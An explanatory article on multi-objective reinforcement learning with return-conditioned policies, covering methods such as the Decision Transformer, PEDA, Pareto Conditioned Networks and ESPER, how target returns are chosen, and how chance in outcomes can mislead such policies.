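# Trade-offs between objectives in policies conditioned on several returns

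## Policies that take desired returns as an input

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts step by step and receives numerical rewards based on the results. It usually looks for the way of acting that collects the most reward. A smaller line of work, which took its present shape around 2019, trains a system to act in many ways, good and bad, and lets the user choose among them by entering the amount of reward they want. When several quantities matter, such as how safely a car drives and how far it gets, the input can include a number for each, so the same trained network can produce a cautious drive or a hasty one on request.

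### States, rewards and returns

At each step, the system observes a state, a description of its situation such as the positions and speeds of nearby cars, and takes an action, such as braking. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in any state. After acting, the system receives a reward, a number that scores the step, and observes a new state.

An objective is a quantity on which a policy is scored, with its own reward. With several objectives, the reward is a vector with one number per objective. Adding these numbers into a single total hides what went wrong. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that has smashed a vase. With a single score, the robot can only explain that it did not swerve because swerving would have lowered the score by 3.451 points.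 Separate scores allow a usable explanation: swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the family dog by 0.5%.

The vector return of a run is the sum of its reward vectors, objective by objective. The return-to-go is the same sum started at the present step t and carried to the last step n:

Gₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₙ

Many papers also multiply later rewards by a discount factor below one, so that earlier rewards count for more.

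An invented example illustrates these terms and is used again in later arguments. A car is stopped at a busy junction. A log of earlier drives contains three kinds of run, each scored on safety and progress, with higher scores being better.

| Run | Safety | Progress | Share of logged runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 0 | 45% |
| Creep | 4 | 4 | 10% |
| Rush | 0 | 10 | 45% |

The car makes one choice at the junction, and each choice always leads to the return in its row. Chance plays no part.

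### Training on logged runs

A return-conditioned policy chooses actions based on the current state and a requested return, called the target return. *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019) describes how to train one by supervised learning, which needs examples with correct answers, from a log that contains many poor actions. An action that led to a mediocre return is still a correct answer when that mediocre return is the one requested. Every logged step therefore yields a training example consisting of the state, the return that followed and the action taken, and the network learns to predict the action from the other two. Training maximises the average of log π(a | s, G) over the logged steps, where π(a | s, G) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s when the target return is G.

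The network approximates a frequency, which Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) write as a ratio of counts in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*. It is the fraction of logged stretches whose first action was a, among all those that start in state s and collect return G in a given number of steps. Suppose the junction log holds 100 runs. Ten of them collected (4, 4), and all ten began by creeping. None of the other 90 began that way. A request for (4, 4) therefore gives creeping a probability of 10/10. A network trained on the same log without the return as an input would copy the overall mixture of first actions and creep one time in ten.

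*A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same relation for vector returns as Bayes' rule. The conditioned policy multiplies each action's probability under the behaviour policy (whatever produced the log) by a ratio, which is the probability of the requested return after that action divided by its overall probability. For Creep, the ratio is 1/0.1 and the behaviour policy's probability is 10%, so the conditioned policy chooses Creep with probability 1. For Wait and Rush, the ratio is zero, so it never chooses them.

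Counting only works for queries that appear in the log, though. No logged run collected (5, 5), so the ratio for that request is 0/0. In problems with continuous states, almost every query is missing from the log, so Srivastava and colleagues fit a network that can generalise from similar cases. However, the training objective does not determine what the network does when the request is far above anything in the log, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out.

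A network can also learn to ignore the return and predict the action from the state alone. To guard against this, Kumar and colleagues multiplied an encoding of the return into every intermediate layer, which worked substantially better in their experiments than using the return as one more input number.

### From upside-down reinforcement learning to the Decision Transformer

Several papers introduced this idea at about the same time. Schmidhuber (2019) called his paper *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* because his method takes the desired reward as an input and outputs an action, whereas conventional methods predict reward from actions. The commands have the form "get so much reward within so much time", and the desired reward is already a vector in this paper. In one example, a robot with a low battery should reach its charger under the command "small desirable pain, small desirable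 time". Any two moments in a run define a command that the run fulfilled, so Schmidhuber estimates that a 1,000-step run supplies about half a million training examples.

Srivastava and colleagues turned the proposal into working agents, and Kumar and colleagues independently developed a closely related method. Both groups let the agent gather new runs during training and raised the requested returns as the runs improved. This is sensible if the aim is a high score, but it can weaken control over the rest of the range of returns. Srivastava and colleagues kept only the best runs for training, and they warn that the finished agent may no longer follow requests for low returns.

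Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained on a fixed log instead of gathering new runs, a setting known as offline reinforcement learning. They used a transformer, the architecture behind language models, which reads the last K steps as a sequence of returns-to-go, states and actions and predicts the next action. Their method averaged 74.7 on nine data sets of simulated robot locomotion, where an expert scores 100. Conservative Q-Learning, then a leading conventional method, averaged 63.9, and imitation without the return input averaged 46.4. On four Atari games, the Decision Transformer roughly matched or beat Conservative Q-Learning on three but scored far lower on Qbert, with 15.4 against 104.2.

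It is unclear how much of this is due to the transformer. Chen and colleagues tried a small network that sees only the current step and found that it did worse. But Zhu, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making via Offline Multi-Objective RL*, cite later work by Emmons and colleagues in which a plain multilayer network did about as well, though they add that it becomes unstable when the requested return is very large. The transformer and the multilayer network both take the desired return as an input, and methods outside robotics have since adopted this approach. For instance, *RC-GRPO* (2026) marks the training examples of tool-using language models with reward labels.

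The user sets a target return, and the network proposes an action for the current state. After each action, the program subtracts the reward just collected from the target, and the remainder becomes the target for the next step. For example, if a car has a target of (4, 4) for safety and progress and has collected (3, 1) partway through its run, the next input is (1, 3), because it has little safety reward left to collect but most of the progress reward. The subtraction keeps the target consistent with the returns-to-go that the network was trained on. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the method's closed-loop control, since each new action depends on what has happened so far. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) describes the single network as a family of policies indexed by the target return.

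### Which outcomes are worth asking for

With a single objective, the best return is the highest one, but with two, many pairs of outcomes can't be ranked without deciding which objective matters more. Pareto dominance identifies outcomes that are worse than others under any reasonable priorities. One outcome dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of achievable outcomes that no other achievable outcome dominates, so improving one objective from a point on the front makes another worse.

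All three runs at the junction are on the front because none dominates another. Wait beats Creep on safety (10 to 4) but loses on progress (0 to 4). Creep beats Rush on safety (4 to 0) but loses on progress (4 to 10). Wait beats Rush on safety by the largest possible margin and loses on progress by the same margin. A fourth run with the return (3, 4) would not be on the front, because Creep has the same progress and more safety.

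Researchers often need to compare two sets of outcomes, such as those that two trained policies can reach. They usually compare the sets by hypervolume, which is the volume of all outcomes that a set dominates, measured from a reference point at the bad end of the scale. A larger hypervolume is better. According to *The Hypervolume Indicator* (2020), the measure is appealing because a single number reflects both how close a set is to the true front and how varied it is along that front.

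Hypervolume depends heavily on the reference point, as *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) stresses. In the junction example, measured from (0, 0), Wait and Rush enclose no area because each scores zero on one objective, so Creep supplies the entire hypervolume of 4 × 4 = 16. The rule in that paper places the reference point a tenth of the range below the worst value, here at (−1, −1), and the three runs together then score 37. From (−10, −10) they score 316. Creep adds 16 each time, which is the whole score in the first case and about a twentieth of it in the last. A small difference in hypervolume may therefore hide the loss of a compromise that a user would have wanted. Reymond, Bargiacchi and Nowé (2022) use hypervolume in *Pareto Conditioned Networks*, but they also caution that a change in it need not mean a matching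 change in usefulness.

### A single run and the average of many

A policy's expected return is the average of the returns it would collect over very many runs. It can differ from the return of every single run. The logged driving at the junction has an expected return of 0.45 × (10, 0) + 0.10 × (4, 4) + 0.45 × (0, 10) = (4.9, 4.9), but no drive in the log had that return.

The difference affects which policies are on the Pareto front. A policy that tosses a fair coin between Wait and Rush has an expected return of (5, 5), which dominates Creep's (4, 4). Creep is therefore off the front if random policies are allowed and only averages count, but on it if the comparison is between single runs or between policies that always make the same choice.

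The right comparison depends on who bears the outcome. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, contrast a company that processes large numbers of videos a day with a patient who undergoes a treatment once. The company can judge a policy by its average power use and delay, but the patient gets only one outcome, so an average is of no use to them. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) constructs a case in which one policy averages 50% more than another on both objectives, yet every run of it is worth nothing to the user. Similarly, for a passenger who needs at least 4 on each objective, the coin-tossing car fails on every trip and Creep succeeds on every trip. Reymond and colleagues restrict their method to deterministic policies for a related reason. The operator of a hydroelectric plant would not accept a policy that might drain the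 reservoir, however good its average.

A target return applies to a single run, because the network learned from the returns of individual logged runs. Srivastava and colleagues note that the desired return is not an expected value.

### Three controls for the user

The most direct way to control such a policy is to specify a target return for each objective. With the networks of Reymond and colleagues, the user picks a target such as (4, 4) and the number of steps in which to reach it, and the network outputs actions intended to reproduce the behaviour that produced that return.

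A second option is to give the policy preference weights, which are non-negative numbers, usually summing to one, that set how much each objective counts. Zhu and colleagues feed them to the policy together with the vector return-to-go, which they could do because their log of 1.8 million simulated robot runs records the weights under which the robot was acting in each run. With weights, the user does not need to know which returns are possible. Zhu and colleagues instead fit a separate mapping from weights to suitable target returns, because setting the target for every objective to its maximum would request a combination that no logged run achieved.

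*CtRL-Sim* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2024), a method for simulating traffic, uses a third control, a tilt coefficient for each objective. Its network predicts how likely each return is in the current situation, draws a return from that prediction, and chooses an action to match. Without tilting, this imitates the logged drivers. A positive coefficient exponentially reweights the prediction before the draw to make high returns more likely, and a negative one makes low returns more likely. The simulated drivers have separate coefficients for reaching the goal, avoiding other vehicles and avoiding the road edge. Negative values are useful because developers of self-driving software want to test it against bad drivers as well as good ones.

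At the junction, the three controls use different information. The target (4, 4) identifies Creep directly, and Creep's rarity in the log matters only if ten examples are too few to learn from. Equal weights on safety and progress don't identify a run until someone works out which outcome scores highest under them, and Creep is an unsupported point, meaning that no choice of weights selects it. Tilting starts from the logged shares of 45%, 10% and 45%, so how often earlier drivers crept forward directly affects how often the tilted policy does.

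## Asking for a particular return on each objective

Setting a target return lets the user specify an outcome directly, but it also makes it easy to specify one that no run can produce. Much of the research on this method has therefore focused on how to choose target returns.

### From a request to an action

In Pareto Conditioned Networks, by Reymond and colleagues, the network receives the current state, the return it should still collect on each objective and the number of steps left. It outputs a score for each possible action, and the program takes the action with the highest score. The program then subtracts the reward received on each objective from the target, as usual, and lowers the step count by one, though never below one.

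At the junction, a request for (4, 4) selects Creep, while a request for (10, 10) matches none of the 100 logged runs.

Objectives often come in different units, such as metres and joules, so most methods rescale them first. If the junction log recorded progress in units a hundred times smaller, Creep's return would be (4, 400), and progress would outweigh safety in the network's input. Zhu and colleagues subtract the lowest value in the log for each objective and divide by the difference between the highest and lowest values. Creep then becomes (0.4, 0.4) whatever the units. But extreme runs set the scale. If a single logged drive had made 40 units of progress instead of 10, Creep's progress would shrink to 0.1, leaving a much smaller difference between waiting and creeping in the network's input.

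### Why the best value on every objective is usually impossible

With one objective, users often request the highest return in the log, or some multiple of it. Applying this rule to each objective at the junction gives (10, 10), which combines the safety of Wait with the progress of Rush. A run that achieved both maxima would dominate every run with a different return, and the Pareto front would be a single point, so the request is possible only when the objectives don't conflict. Users can make a similar mistake by pairing a low cost limit with a high reward. Requesting the maximum for each objective is still a natural baseline, and one of the driving experiments described later uses it.

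Networks that fit the log equally well can respond differently to such a request. At the junction, a network that generalises by distance would choose Creep, because its scores of (4, 4) are about 8.5 units from (10, 10), while those of Wait and Rush are each 10 away. A network that responds to each number separately might associate the safety score with Wait and the progress score with Rush, and choose each half the time. If the action is a speed rather than a choice from a list, the network might output a speed between those of Wait and Rush that no logged driver used.

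Subtracting the collected rewards from a target that is too high can make the problem worse during a run. Suppose a user asks a robot for 1,000 points in 500 steps, or 2 per step, but the robot can earn only 1.5 per step. After 400 steps it has 600 points, which leaves a target of 400 points in 100 steps, or 4 per step. The target was slightly too high at the start and is now far outside anything in the log.

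Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *MODULI*, report that requesting the maximum on every objective lowers performance for some preferences, because the log's maxima come from runs that pursued different compromises. They therefore train a model on the log's undominated runs to predict the best return vector for given preference weights, and divide each run's returns by this prediction. Requesting 1 on every objective then means matching the best runs with those weights. If the log had recorded Creep under equal weights, an accurate prediction for those weights would be (4, 4), and the request (1, 1) would correspond to Creep instead of the impossible (10, 10). When good runs are too scarce to train this model, Yuan and colleagues scale by the lowest and highest returns among runs with similar weights.

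### How PEDA turns preferences into targets

Zhu and colleagues' method, Pareto-Efficient Decision Agents (PEDA), asks the user only for preference weights, and the program works out the target return. One version, MODT(P), extends the Decision Transformer and reads the last 20 steps. The other, MORvS(P), is a plain multilayer network that reads only the current step. The P stands for the preference input.

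Zhu and colleagues first gave the transformer the weights as a separate item in its input sequence, but the weights tended to have little effect on its predictions. They therefore attach the weights to every state, action and return-to-go before the first layer. MORvS(P) receives the state, the weights and the average return-to-go as one combined input. Both models learn by minimising the squared difference between the predicted action and the logged one.

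The program rescales the return-to-go on each objective, multiplies it by that objective's weight, and gives the result to the networks. With weights of (0.7, 0.3) and a rescaled return-to-go of (0.5, 0.8), the input is (0.35, 0.24). Zhu and colleagues found that this multiplication made training slightly more stable, although in principle it adds no information because the networks also receive the weights.

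To choose the starting target, Zhu and colleagues fit a linear regression that predicts returns from weights. As the weight on running rises, for instance, the target for running rises and the target for jumping falls. They fit the regression only on runs by well-trained policies, because fitting it on poor runs would set the targets too low. PEDA's results on lower-quality data therefore depend partly on targets learned from better data, although they expect that the best runs in a lower-quality dataset would work almost as well.

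A straight line only roughly approximates a front that bends. Suppose the junction log gave Wait the weights (1, 0), Creep (0.5, 0.5) and Rush (0, 1). A least-squares line through the 100 runs predicts a target of (4.9, 4.9) for equal weights. No run had that return, but it is close enough to Creep's that a network may well choose Creep. The error would be larger if the front bent more sharply or the logged outcomes were further apart. Zhu and colleagues mention other regression and clustering methods as possible replacements.

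### The D4MORL data

Zhu and colleagues released their log of 1.8 million runs as a benchmark called D4MORL. It contains about 867 million steps in six simulated robot environments. In HalfCheetah, Swimmer and Walker2d, the trade-off is between speed and energy use. In Ant, it is between distance along one axis and distance along another, and in Hopper, it is between running and jumping. A second Hopper environment adds energy use as a third objective.

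The runs come from collections of policies that an earlier algorithm, PGMORL, trained for different trade-offs between objectives. The collections range from about 70 policies for Ant to 2,445 for the three-objective Hopper. For each run, the program draws random preference weights, picks the policy that best matches them and records up to 500 steps. The expert data follow that policy exactly. In most of the amateur data, the program multiplies 65% of the actions by a random factor between 0.35 and 1.65.

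According to the appendix, the program picks the policy whose share of total return on each objective is closest to the weights. A weight of 0.7 on speed therefore leads to a policy that earns about 70% of its total return from speed, which may not be the policy with the highest weighted sum. At the junction, this rule would match equal weights to Creep because Creep earns half of its total return from each objective, even though no weighted sum selects it.

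A method that matches the data-generating policies has not necessarily found the true Pareto front. *Population-Free Pareto Tracking for Sample-Efficient Multi-Policy MORL* (2025) points out that PGMORL is prone to getting stuck in local optima, so its runs are often suboptimal.

### How well PEDA reproduces the front

To measure hypervolume, Zhu and colleagues ran each trained network with hundreds of evenly spaced preference weights. The table gives their results on expert data with the widest spread of preferences. "Imitation" means a network that receives the weights but no return.

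| Environment (unit) | Data-generating policies | MORvS(P) | MODT(P) | MORvS without weights | MODT without weights | Imitation with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (10⁶) | 6.32 | 6.41 | 6.21 | 5.52 | 5.52 | 4.88 |
| HalfCheetah (10⁶) | 5.79 | 5.78 | 5.73 | 4.19 | 5.59 | 5.54 |
| Hopper (10⁷) | 2.09 | 2.02 | 2.00 | 1.73 | 1.68 | 1.23 |
| Hopper, three objectives (10¹⁰) | 3.73 | 3.42 | 3.38 | 2.53 | 1.05 | 2.29 |
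| Swimmer (10⁴) | 3.25 | 3.24 | 3.15 | 3.19 | 2.49 | 3.21 |
| Walker2d (10⁶) | 5.21 | 5.14 | 4.89 | 5.10 | 0.65 | 3.74 |

MORvS(P) comes within 4% of the data-generating policies on every two-objective task and slightly exceeds them on Ant. It falls 8% short on the three-objective Hopper task. Adding the weights helps both networks on every task, but the gains vary widely. MORvS gains 38% on HalfCheetah and less than 2% on Swimmer and Walker2d, while MODT rises from 0.65 million to 4.89 million on Walker2d.

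The HalfCheetah result is less impressive than it looks because speed and energy saving conflict much less than the objectives at the junction. The reward formulas cap each at 5 points per step, or 2,500 over a full run, so the hypervolume measured from zero cannot exceed 2,500 × 2,500, or 6.25 million. The data-generating policies already cover 93% of that, so the robot can score fairly well on both objectives at once. Even imitation with weights reaches 5.54 million.

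It's also unclear how much the separate target for each objective contributes. Zhu and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah by replacing the vector return-to-go with its weighted sum. Without weights as an input, this cut MODT's score from 5.59 to 4.43 million and MORvS's from 4.19 to 2.89 million. With weights, MORvS(P) stayed at 5.78 million and MODT(P) fell only from 5.73 to 5.70 million. On this task, the vector target mostly conveys preferences that the weights can convey just as well. The return input itself matters more on Ant and Walker2d, where MORvS(P) beats imitation with the same weights by 31% and 37%.

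On the amateur data, MORvS(P) beats the data-generating policies on Ant, HalfCheetah and Swimmer, roughly matches them on Walker2d and falls about 10% short on both versions of Hopper. It can beat them because asking for a high return steers it towards the better runs in a mixed log. Its score also depends on how well the data cover the range of weights. When Zhu and colleagues trained it on amateur HalfCheetah runs clustered around similar weights, it scored 4.80 million instead of 5.77 million.

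Zhu and colleagues tested whether requests produced the returns they named, which hypervolume doesn't measure, by plotting requested returns against achieved ones on the two-objective tasks. The points lie close to the line of perfect agreement when the request is within the range of the data, and Zhu and colleagues report that some requests beyond that range also work. Hopper and Walker2d were the hardest tasks, with more outcomes that others dominated. However, the plots use rescaled returns multiplied by the preference weights, which shrinks errors on objectives with low weights. If an objective has a weight of 0.1, a miss of half its range appears as an error of only 0.05.

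Li, Rozada and Ribeiro (2026), in *Learning Policy Representations for Steerable Behavior Synthesis*, measure the error on a related task. They compress policies into points in a learned space and search it for one whose predicted return on one objective matches a target while another objective stays above a minimum. In 100 trials with their own HalfCheetah data, the search found a suitable point 98% of the time. When they ran the resulting policies, the returns missed the target by 11.67% on average, while violations of the minimum averaged 0.13%. When they let the search leave the region covered by the training data, predicted and actual returns diverged, which can also happen when the target is impossible to reach.

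### Requesting returns that the agent has already seen

PEDA predicts a target from the weights, whereas Reymond and colleagues keep a list of returns that the agent has collected. After training, the user picks an undominated return from the list. At the junction, the list would contain (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10), but not (10, 10).

The agent builds this list as it learns. It starts with random runs and trains on them. It then picks an undominated return at random and raises the request on one objective by a random amount, up to one standard deviation of that objective among the undominated returns. If the resulting run is good, it joins the training data. To stop the data from filling with near-copies, the program discards runs that are far from the front or crowded together with others.

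Reymond and colleagues limit the increase to keep requests within the range of achievable returns, but whether this works depends on how the outcomes are spaced. At the junction, the standard deviation of progress is about 4.1, so from (4, 4) the agent could request anything up to about (4, 8.1). No run returns more than 4 on both objectives, so every such request fails. During training, a failed request only wastes a run, and the user can still choose from returns that the agent has collected.

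Pareto Conditioned Networks tested its method on Deep Sea Treasure, a small grid world in which a submarine trades fuel for treasure. The Pareto front has ten points and curves inwards, so weighted sums miss the compromises in the middle. The method found all ten points in its best run. The Radial Algorithm, which trains a separate policy for each direction of compromise, found only the two extremes. Yet its average hypervolume was 22,437, less than 2% below the new method's 22,845. The gap was much clearer on a second measure, which compares each point on the true front with the nearest outcome found. The worst-case error on this measure was 0.667 for the Radial Algorithm and 0.039 for Pareto Conditioned Networks.

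The method also achieved a higher hypervolume than both rivals on a mining task with three objectives and on a traffic-light task with images as input. In mazes with up to nine objectives, it generally covered the front better than its rivals, though with four or fewer objectives another method sometimes had a smaller worst-case error. The original network needs a fixed list of actions, so it can't directly control robots like those in D4MORL, whose actions are continuous. *Exploring the Pareto front of multi-objective COVID-19 mitigation policies using reinforcement learning* (2022) uses the method to find compromises in pandemic policy.

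### Estimating which returns are achievable

A list of past returns is less useful when the starting state keeps changing, because a return that was possible from one state may be impossible from another. Li, Hasson and colleagues (2024) address this problem in *Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning for Multi-Objective Recommendation*, which deals with online shops where each visitor has a different history and the objectives are clicks and purchases. Their method, MOGCSL, estimates which returns are possible from the current state.

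The program uses two generative models. The first learns which returns tend to follow a given state, and the program samples candidate targets from it. The second predicts the return that the policy would actually achieve if given each candidate. The program averages several predictions per candidate, ranks the averages with a utility function (a rule that scores each vector according to what the user values), and gives the policy the target with the highest-ranked average.

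At the junction, the utility could be the lower of the two scores, which is 4 for Creep and 0 for Wait and Rush. The program would then choose (4, 4) whenever that return is among the candidates. But if the first model reproduces the log's shares, only one candidate in ten will be (4, 4). Ten draws will miss it 35% of the time, so the program needs many draws to find a rare compromise reliably.

A more basic weakness of the second model is that it can fit its training data by copying the requested return. Its examples come from the log, where the program labels each run with the return it collected, so the requested and achieved returns are the same number. Li and colleagues justify this setup by arguing that the policy learned to imitate runs that achieved exactly the requested return. That assumes the policy succeeds, so the model can't learn from these examples when the policy fails. The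 assumption is weakest when a logged return was partly due to luck, which the next section examines.

Simple rules, such as multiplying the average logged return by a fixed factor, also worked reasonably well in Li and colleagues' experiments. They measured how well the system predicted a visitor's next action and did not compare it with multi-objective reinforcement learning methods such as PEDA, so their results don't show whether the extra models would produce better compromises on a robot.

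### Where PEDA stands now

Newer methods outperform PEDA, but the size of the gap depends on the data. *Policy-regularized Offline Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that doesn't condition on returns. It learns to estimate each action's future return on every objective and uses those estimates to improve the policy, with a penalty for straying from the logged behaviour. The method doesn't need the recorded preference weights, but it uses 30 trial runs to adjust the penalty for each new preference.

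On amateur data, the diffusion version of this method beat MORvS(P) on four of five tasks, for example by 6.15 million to 5.81 million on Ant. On expert data the results were mixed, and MORvS(P) clearly won on Hopper, by 19.7 million to 16.7 million. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to PEDA's dependence on good demonstrations. The diffusion version's lead was much larger on a separate data set whose logged policies all had the same fixed preference. On the medium-quality HalfCheetah runs in that set, MORvS(P) scored 11.7 million, below the 13.2 million of the logged runs, while the diffusion version reached 35.6 million. PEDA had to infer the preferences from the returns there, but it also had few examples of other trade-offs to imitate.

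These comparisons only hold within a single paper. Lin and colleagues measured 6.08 million for MORvS(P) on the expert Ant data, 5% less than Zhu and colleagues did, and this gap is larger than many of the differences between methods. Lin and colleagues attribute such discrepancies to slight differences in evaluation.

The most recent comparison is by Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, FP2, generates short sequences of states and actions. They train it first on a broad set of runs and then on the best ones, and they request the maximum on Yuan and colleagues' preference-dependent scale. They removed 30% of the expert data to create either gaps in the range of preferences or a narrower range.

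When the data had gaps, FP2's hypervolume was within 2% of MORvS(P)'s on all five two-objective tasks, with MORvS(P) slightly ahead on Ant. When the data covered a narrower range, FP2 led by 3% to 8% on those tasks. Its lead was largest on the three-objective Hopper, at 13% and 15%. In most cases, FP2's outcomes were more evenly spread along the front. The results barely changed when Yang and colleagues swapped in a different generative model, so they credit the staged training with most of the improvement.

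They also measured whether the outcome fits the preferences the user entered, which hypervolume does not capture. Their alignment score runs from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the achieved outcome lies at a right angle to the reference outcome. On Hopper with gaps in the data, the second training stage raised FP2's hypervolume from 2.01 × 10⁷ to 2.08 × 10⁷, the best of any method compared, but lowered its alignment from 0.92 to 0.56. After that stage, the policy could reach a better set of compromises but was worse at delivering the one the user requested.

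## When a requested outcome depends on chance

At the junction, each action always leads to the same return, so any run with the requested return is a reliable example to copy. In real traffic, the same manoeuvre can end in a safe arrival or a collision, depending on what other drivers do. Some logged runs therefore reached their return through luck, and a policy that copies their actions may not get the same return.

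### Copying the action without the luck

In a second invented example, where outcomes depend on chance, a car can go straight across a busy road or take a detour. Going straight always gets the car there on time, but 10% of those runs include a collision. The detour never leads to a collision, but it gets the car there on time in only half of its runs. The log contains 100 runs of each.

| Action | On time, no collision | On time, collision | Late, no collision |
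|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Detour | 50 | 0 | 50 |

Suppose the user requests an on-time arrival without a collision. The probability that a run from state s begins with action a and ends with the requested outcome G equals both P(a | s) × P(G | s, a) and P(G | s) × P(a | s, G). Dividing by P(G | s) gives the Bayes' rule relation from the first section:

P(a | s, G) = P(a | s) × P(G | s, a) / P(G | s)

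*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) explains that, with unlimited data, a return-conditioned policy learns the probability of each action in the logged data given the state and the requested outcome. This probability is proportional to how often the action was taken in that state times the probability that the requested outcome followed it.

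Go and Detour are equally common, so only the second factor matters. The policy therefore chooses Go with probability 0.9/1.4, or 64%. A tenth of those runs end in a collision, so 6.4% of all runs do, although the user asked for none. Imitating the log without any request would cause collisions in only 5% of runs.

The collision rate rises because the ten Go runs that crashed don't match the request, so Go looks perfectly safe among the runs that do. The 64% figure correctly gives the share of safe, punctual runs that began with Go, but it doesn't measure how safe Go is. More data or a larger network would only bring the policy closer to 64%.

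Other requests also have unexpected effects:

| Request | Matching runs | Chance of Go | Collisions | On time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation) | 200 | 50% | 5.0% | 75% |
| No collision | 190 | 47% | 4.7% | 74% |
| On time, no collision | 140 | 64% | 6.4% | 82% |
| Late, no collision | 50 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Requesting only a collision-free run barely changes the policy, because most Go runs are safe too. The one request that prevents collisions is for a late arrival, which only Detour produces. Half of the runs under that request still arrive on time.

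### More objectives leave fewer matching runs

Each additional objective can only reduce the number of logged runs that match the request. If half of the remaining runs meet each new requirement, only about one run in a thousand will match a request with ten objectives.

Success in the remaining runs may also depend more on luck. Suppose the user also wants a free parking space, and that drivers found one after 20% of the safe Go runs and 10% of the punctual Detour runs. Only 23 of the 200 runs now match the request, and 18 of those are Go runs, so the policy chooses Go 78% of the time. Collisions rise to 7.8%, and only about 15% of runs achieve everything the user requested.

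An extra objective doesn't always have this effect. It depends on whether the car's actions or chance events determine if the objective is met. If the user instead asked the car to stay off the busy road, which the car controls, the request would rule out Go and prevent collisions.

### When return conditioning finds a good policy

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that return conditioning works under three conditions. At least a share α of the logged runs from every starting state must have collected the target return. At every step, the probability that the reward or next state differs from a fixed, predictable result must be at most ε. The target must also fall by the reward collected at each step, which the usual subtraction ensures. For runs of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the average return then falls short of the average target by at most

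ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

If outcomes don't depend on chance, ε is zero and the policy achieves its target. If the target is also the best achievable return, the policy is optimal. But the guarantee weakens quickly as ε grows. In a run of 100 steps, the shortfall can't exceed 100, so the bound is informative only when it is below 100. If a tenth of the logged runs reached the target, that requires ε to be less than 1 in 1,200.

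The theorem covers a single return, but it also applies to several objectives if the only reward is a 1 at the end of each run that meets all of them. In the example, α is then 70% for a safe, punctual arrival and 11.5% when the user also asks for the parking space.

Changing the target doesn't always help. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a choice between two levers that return either 1 or 0. Suppose the better lever returns 1 90% of the time but makes up only 10% of the logged data, while the other returns 1 10% of the time and makes up the other 90%. The two levers are then equally common among the runs that returned 1, so a policy asked for 1 chooses each half the time. It gets 1 in 50% of runs, compared with 90% if it always chose the better lever, and the only other return to request is 0.

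Rare outcomes cause problems even in deterministic tasks. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct one in which the better first action can be identified only from logged runs that include many unusual later choices, each with a probability of 10%. The number of runs needed grows as 10 to the power H/2, where H is the number of steps, so a 20-step task needs about 10 billion runs. Methods that estimate the value of each action avoid this because they can combine good steps from different runs. Return conditioning generally can't, because it labels every step with the return of the run it came from.

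The same weakness appeared in a simulation where a point moves across a plane towards a goal. Each step at the goal earned a reward of 1, but each step in a surrounding ring earned −1, and most logged runs that reached the goal had spent longer in the ring than at the goal. Neither the Decision Transformer nor a plain return-conditioned network learned to earn a positive return. Both did well when the reward rose gradually towards the goal, though a value-based method still did better.

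### Conditioning on average outcomes

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates selection for luck with a gambling task that has three actions. The first always pays 1. The second pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5, and the third also loses on average. All three appear equally often in the log. A policy asked for a return of 1 chooses the second action one time in three and averages −0.17, although the first action guarantees a return of 1.

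Their fix, called ESPER, replaces each run's return with the average return of similar runs. It first trains a network to sort the runs into groups. The group label should help predict which actions the agent took, but it must not help a second network predict how the environment responded. ESPER then trains the policy on each group's average return. In the driving example, successful sorting would put all the Go runs in one group, including the ten collisions, and all the Detour runs in the other.

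Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with the Decision Transformer and Conservative Q-Learning on three tasks where the highest possible average score is 1. On the gambling task, the Decision Transformer scored −0.02 at its best target, while the other two methods scored 1. On a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, the Decision Transformer scored 0.57, Conservative Q-Learning 0.70 and ESPER 0.81. Training the Decision Transformer on all 5 million steps in the log instead of 5% of them didn't help. ESPER also gave the user more control, as its win rate ranged from about 30% to 80% depending on the target.

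The third task was Connect Four against an opponent who sometimes failed to defend the rightmost column. The log included games by a player who always chose that column and so won some of them by luck. ESPER scored 0.99 and Conservative Q-Learning 0.61. The Decision Transformer's result is unclear, because Paster and colleagues report 0.8 in their results table but at most 0.2 in the text.

ESPER depends on how well it sorts the runs. Paster and colleagues warn that the sorting can fail when the environment is hard to predict, and that training is sensitive to its settings. A certain loss of 1 also has the same average as a 10% chance of losing 10, so a request for an average can't distinguish between them.

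### Dichotomy of Control

*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) also separates actions from luck, but it conditions the policy on a learned label instead of a return. The label summarises the future of a logged run, but it must not add any information about the next reward or state beyond what the history and current action already provide. In the driving example, "took Go" is a permissible label, but "arrived safely" is not, because it reveals that a Go run avoided a collision.

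A second network predicts the average return for each label. At run time, the program samples many labels and gives the policy the one with the highest predicted average. Yang and colleagues prove that the policy's actual average return matches the prediction if the log reflects the real environment and training has no error.

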